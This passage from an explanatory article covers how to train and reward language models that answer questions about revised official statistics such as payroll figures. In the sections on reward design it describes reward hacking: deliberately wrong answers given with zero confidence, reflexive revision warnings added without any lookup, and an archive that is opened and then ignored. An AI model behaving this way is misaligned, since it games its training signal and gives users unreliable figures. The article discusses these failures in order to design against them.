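Explanations of what officials knew at the time need more care, because a model writing the example answers may add facts that emerged later. To avoid this, Yan and colleagues had a model turn each year's web pages into questions and answers, then kept only the pairs made up entirely of words from the page and a fixed list of connecting words. A developer could apply the same filter to questions and answers generated from old statistical releases.

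### Why overwriting the old value does harm

Editing a revised figure into a model can erase the model's knowledge of the old one. *Model editing* changes a small share of a model's parameters to replace one fact with another, such as 60,000 with 3,000 when the Bureau revises the figure. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested several editing methods on facts that change over time, such as who leads a country. After one method, MEMIT, had updated the model GPT-J, it correctly answered 99.66% of questions that gave a date and asked about the new facts, but only 2.22% of those about the old ones. GPT-J had known the old facts before the edit, so the edit had erased that knowledge.

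*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama 3 answers questions that specify a date. It finds that the model's early layers process the subject in nearly the same way whatever the date, and that later layers use the date to select an answer. Editing methods usually change the early layers, so a new value inserted there affects the answer for every date.

Their own method looks for a single edit to the model that gives the right answer to three versions of a question: one with the new date, one with the old date and one with no date, which should get the current answer. On real changes since 2023, the edited model answered both dated versions correctly in 37.4% of cases, compared with 19.4% for the best earlier method. In a smaller test, the model got 69% to 78% of undated questions right when the edit included the undated version, and 36% to 45% when it didn't. A set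 of archive examples should therefore contain undated questions too.

Yin and colleagues distinguish between correcting an error, after which a model can forget the old value, and updating a fact that used to be true. A revision is both, because the 3,000 corrects the 60,000 as an estimate of September's hiring, but 60,000 was still the official figure on 15 November. An assistant needs the old value to answer questions about that day.

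Editing would also be hard to apply to payroll figures. Huang and colleagues tested two values per fact, mostly dated by year, but the Bureau typically changes a payroll figure about a dozen times, sometimes after only a few weeks.

### When does a warning pay?

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An archive suits this well because software can check a number against the correct vintage for the question, but warnings need a separate reward.

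Let p be the probability that a question needs a warning, g the reward for a needed warning and c the cost of a needless one. If the model gives no warning, it earns nothing. If it warns, it earns on average

p × g − (1 − p) × c

which is positive only if

p > c / (g + c)

If a needed warning earns a reward of g = 1 and an unneeded one incurs a penalty of c = 0.25, warning raises the expected reward when the probability that it is needed is above 20%. With c = 0, the threshold is zero, so the model learns to always warn. A developer can also subtract m for each missed warning, which lowers the threshold to c / (g + m + c). With g = 1, c = 0.25 and m = 1, the threshold is about 11%.

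The right penalty for unnecessary warnings depends on the mix of training questions. Suppose a needed warning scores 1 point, an unnecessary one loses c points, and giving no warning scores 0. Suppose also that one question in ten needs a warning in ordinary use, and the model can't tell which. With c = 0.25, always warning would lose an average of 0.125 points per question, so the model learns not to warn. If half the training questions need a warning, always warning gains an average of 0.375 points, and the model learns to warn every time. The developer can use a realistic mix or raise the penalty. The ratio of questions that need a warning to those that don't is nine times as high in the balanced set as in ordinary use, so c must also be nine times as high, or 2.25, to produce the same decisions.

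The developer must also define when a warning is "needed". According to Agyekum and Obese, 99.1% of GDP values since 2000 have changed at least once, as have 58% of unemployment rates. If any change counted, a model with a 20% threshold would warn about both series almost every time. The developer should label a warning as needed only for material revisions, such as a change of sign.

A similar rule can teach a model when to give a figure from memory. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the model's probability of being correct is above t. If a developer wants the model to be 75% sure before it states a GDP growth rate without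 searching, a wrong rate should score −3.

### Rewarding honest confidence

These thresholds work only if the model's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. An ordinary reward for correct answers doesn't encourage calibration, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer based on knowledge.

A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score when it states its actual probability estimate. The best known is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

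The Brier score alone would be a bad reward. Suppose a model's best estimate of a growth rate has a 60% chance of being right. If it gives that estimate with 60% confidence, its expected penalty is 0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong rate with 0% confidence, the penalty is zero. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking* and found that it can happen in training on real question sets.

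*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids the problem by adding a point for a correct answer. The honest answer then earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, and the deliberate mistake still earns nothing. Tan and colleagues prove that this combination rewards both accuracy and honesty as long as the Brier penalty has no more weight than the point for correctness. In their experiments on mathematics problems and questions about supplied texts, reward schemes with this property resisted hacking, but the results may not carry over fully to official figures.

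### A range around a first print

A model could also learn to state a range for where a first estimate will end up. A reward for ranges that contain the later value isn't enough, because a model could say "between minus a billion and a billion" and always succeed. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasts, therefore uses the *Winkler score*, a proper scoring rule that penalises both width and misses. For a range from L to U that should contain the later value 80% of the time, the score is

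(U − L) + 10 × (distance by which the later value falls outside the range)

and lower is better. The 10 is 2 divided by 0.2, the share of misses the range allows for. Here are three ranges around September's first estimate of 29,000, scored against the third estimate of 3,000:

| Range | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 to 49,000 | 40,000 | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| −11,000 to 69,000 | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
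| −51,000 to 109,000 | 160,000 | 0 | 160,000 |

The middle range scores best here, but one month is weak evidence. Over many months, ranges get the best average score when the later value falls below them 10% of the time and above them 10% of the time.

If a developer combined several series, scores measured in jobs would outweigh scores measured in percentage points. *QuantSightBench* takes logarithms to make large and small quantities comparable, but job changes can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm. Dividing each score by the usual size of revisions to that series would work better.

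Training a model to give ranges doesn't require reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the right answer is known, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without the randomness of sampling answers. An archive supplies the later value of a revised statistic, so a developer could train ranges this way and use reinforcement learning only for decisions such as whether to search.

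News reports often give only a rounded number or a limit, such as "more than 100,000 jobs". *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) trains a model using the total probability it assigns to all values that fit such a report. A developer could use this method to train a model on old articles without teaching it a false exact figure.

### A forecasting model built for revisions

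A range also needs a fixed target, because the latest value for an old month has been through more revisions than the latest value for a recent one. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes a model, VINTAGE-TS, that forecasts both the first published value for each month and the value that stands 180 days later.

VINTAGE-TS records the period each number describes and the day it became available. For each past date, the model is given only what the agency had published by then. The same rule applies to the answers used in training, so a forecast made in March 2020 can't be trained on a 180-day value that appeared in June 2020. The design adds a small trainable layer to Chronos-2, an existing forecasting model, and gives it each figure's age and past revisions.

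Ahmed has not run the tests on ALFRED data or with Chronos-2. The demonstration used synthetic data and a simple linear model, and adding the revision history made the forecasts worse. Averaged over five random versions of the data, the error in forecasting the 180-day value was 1.23 with the revision history and 1.01 without it. The linear model may have had too many inputs for so little training data, so the idea could still work with a stronger model.

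The demonstration also shows how later data can distort a test. When Ahmed replaced the historical inputs with revised values, the average error fell from 0.75 to 0.67 for the 180-day value but rose from 0.98 to 1.17 for the first print. A developer therefore can't detect leaked revisions just by looking for suspiciously good results.

### Training, tools or instructions?

Training can't give a model a number that the agency hasn't published yet, so an assistant will still have to look up new values. Checking an archive is also the most reliable way to find a past vintage, and a program can calculate a simple range from the spread of past revisions. A model can hardly warn about a break caused by a new method if neither its training data nor its search results mention the change.

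The easiest remedy is to change the model's instructions, which a developer can do in a day. An instruction such as "Check official figures before putting them in a document" may be enough for a capable model. But agents that searched the Treasury Bulletin often stopped at the first plausible value, even though their instructions asked for the latest one.

Training is most useful for habits and judgement, such as checking a figure nobody has questioned, choosing the date a question implies, and leaving out a warning that wouldn't help. Instructions can describe these too, but writing a rule for every case is hard. A developer should probably start with a lookup tool and clear instructions, test the assistant, and then train it on the failures that remain.

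### Caveats without checking

A model trained with these rewards might learn to write "this figure has since been revised" after every payroll number without looking anything up. If 30% of payroll questions need a warning, a model that always gives one still gets a positive average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.125 per question, even though 70% of its warnings would be wrong.

Raising the penalty for needless warnings above 0.43 would remove the incentive for that habit, but it would also discourage some useful warnings. A better remedy is to reward a warning only if it states the earlier value and when the agency replaced it. The developer can also pair similar questions about two months, only one of which has had a large revision, so that the model has to consult the archive to tell them apart.

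Rewarding only the lookup is not enough, since an assistant can open the archive and ignore what it finds. A developer can test for this with a copy of the archive that contains invented values. If the copy gives the November estimate for September as 45,000 and the assistant still writes 60,000, the assistant has not used the archive.
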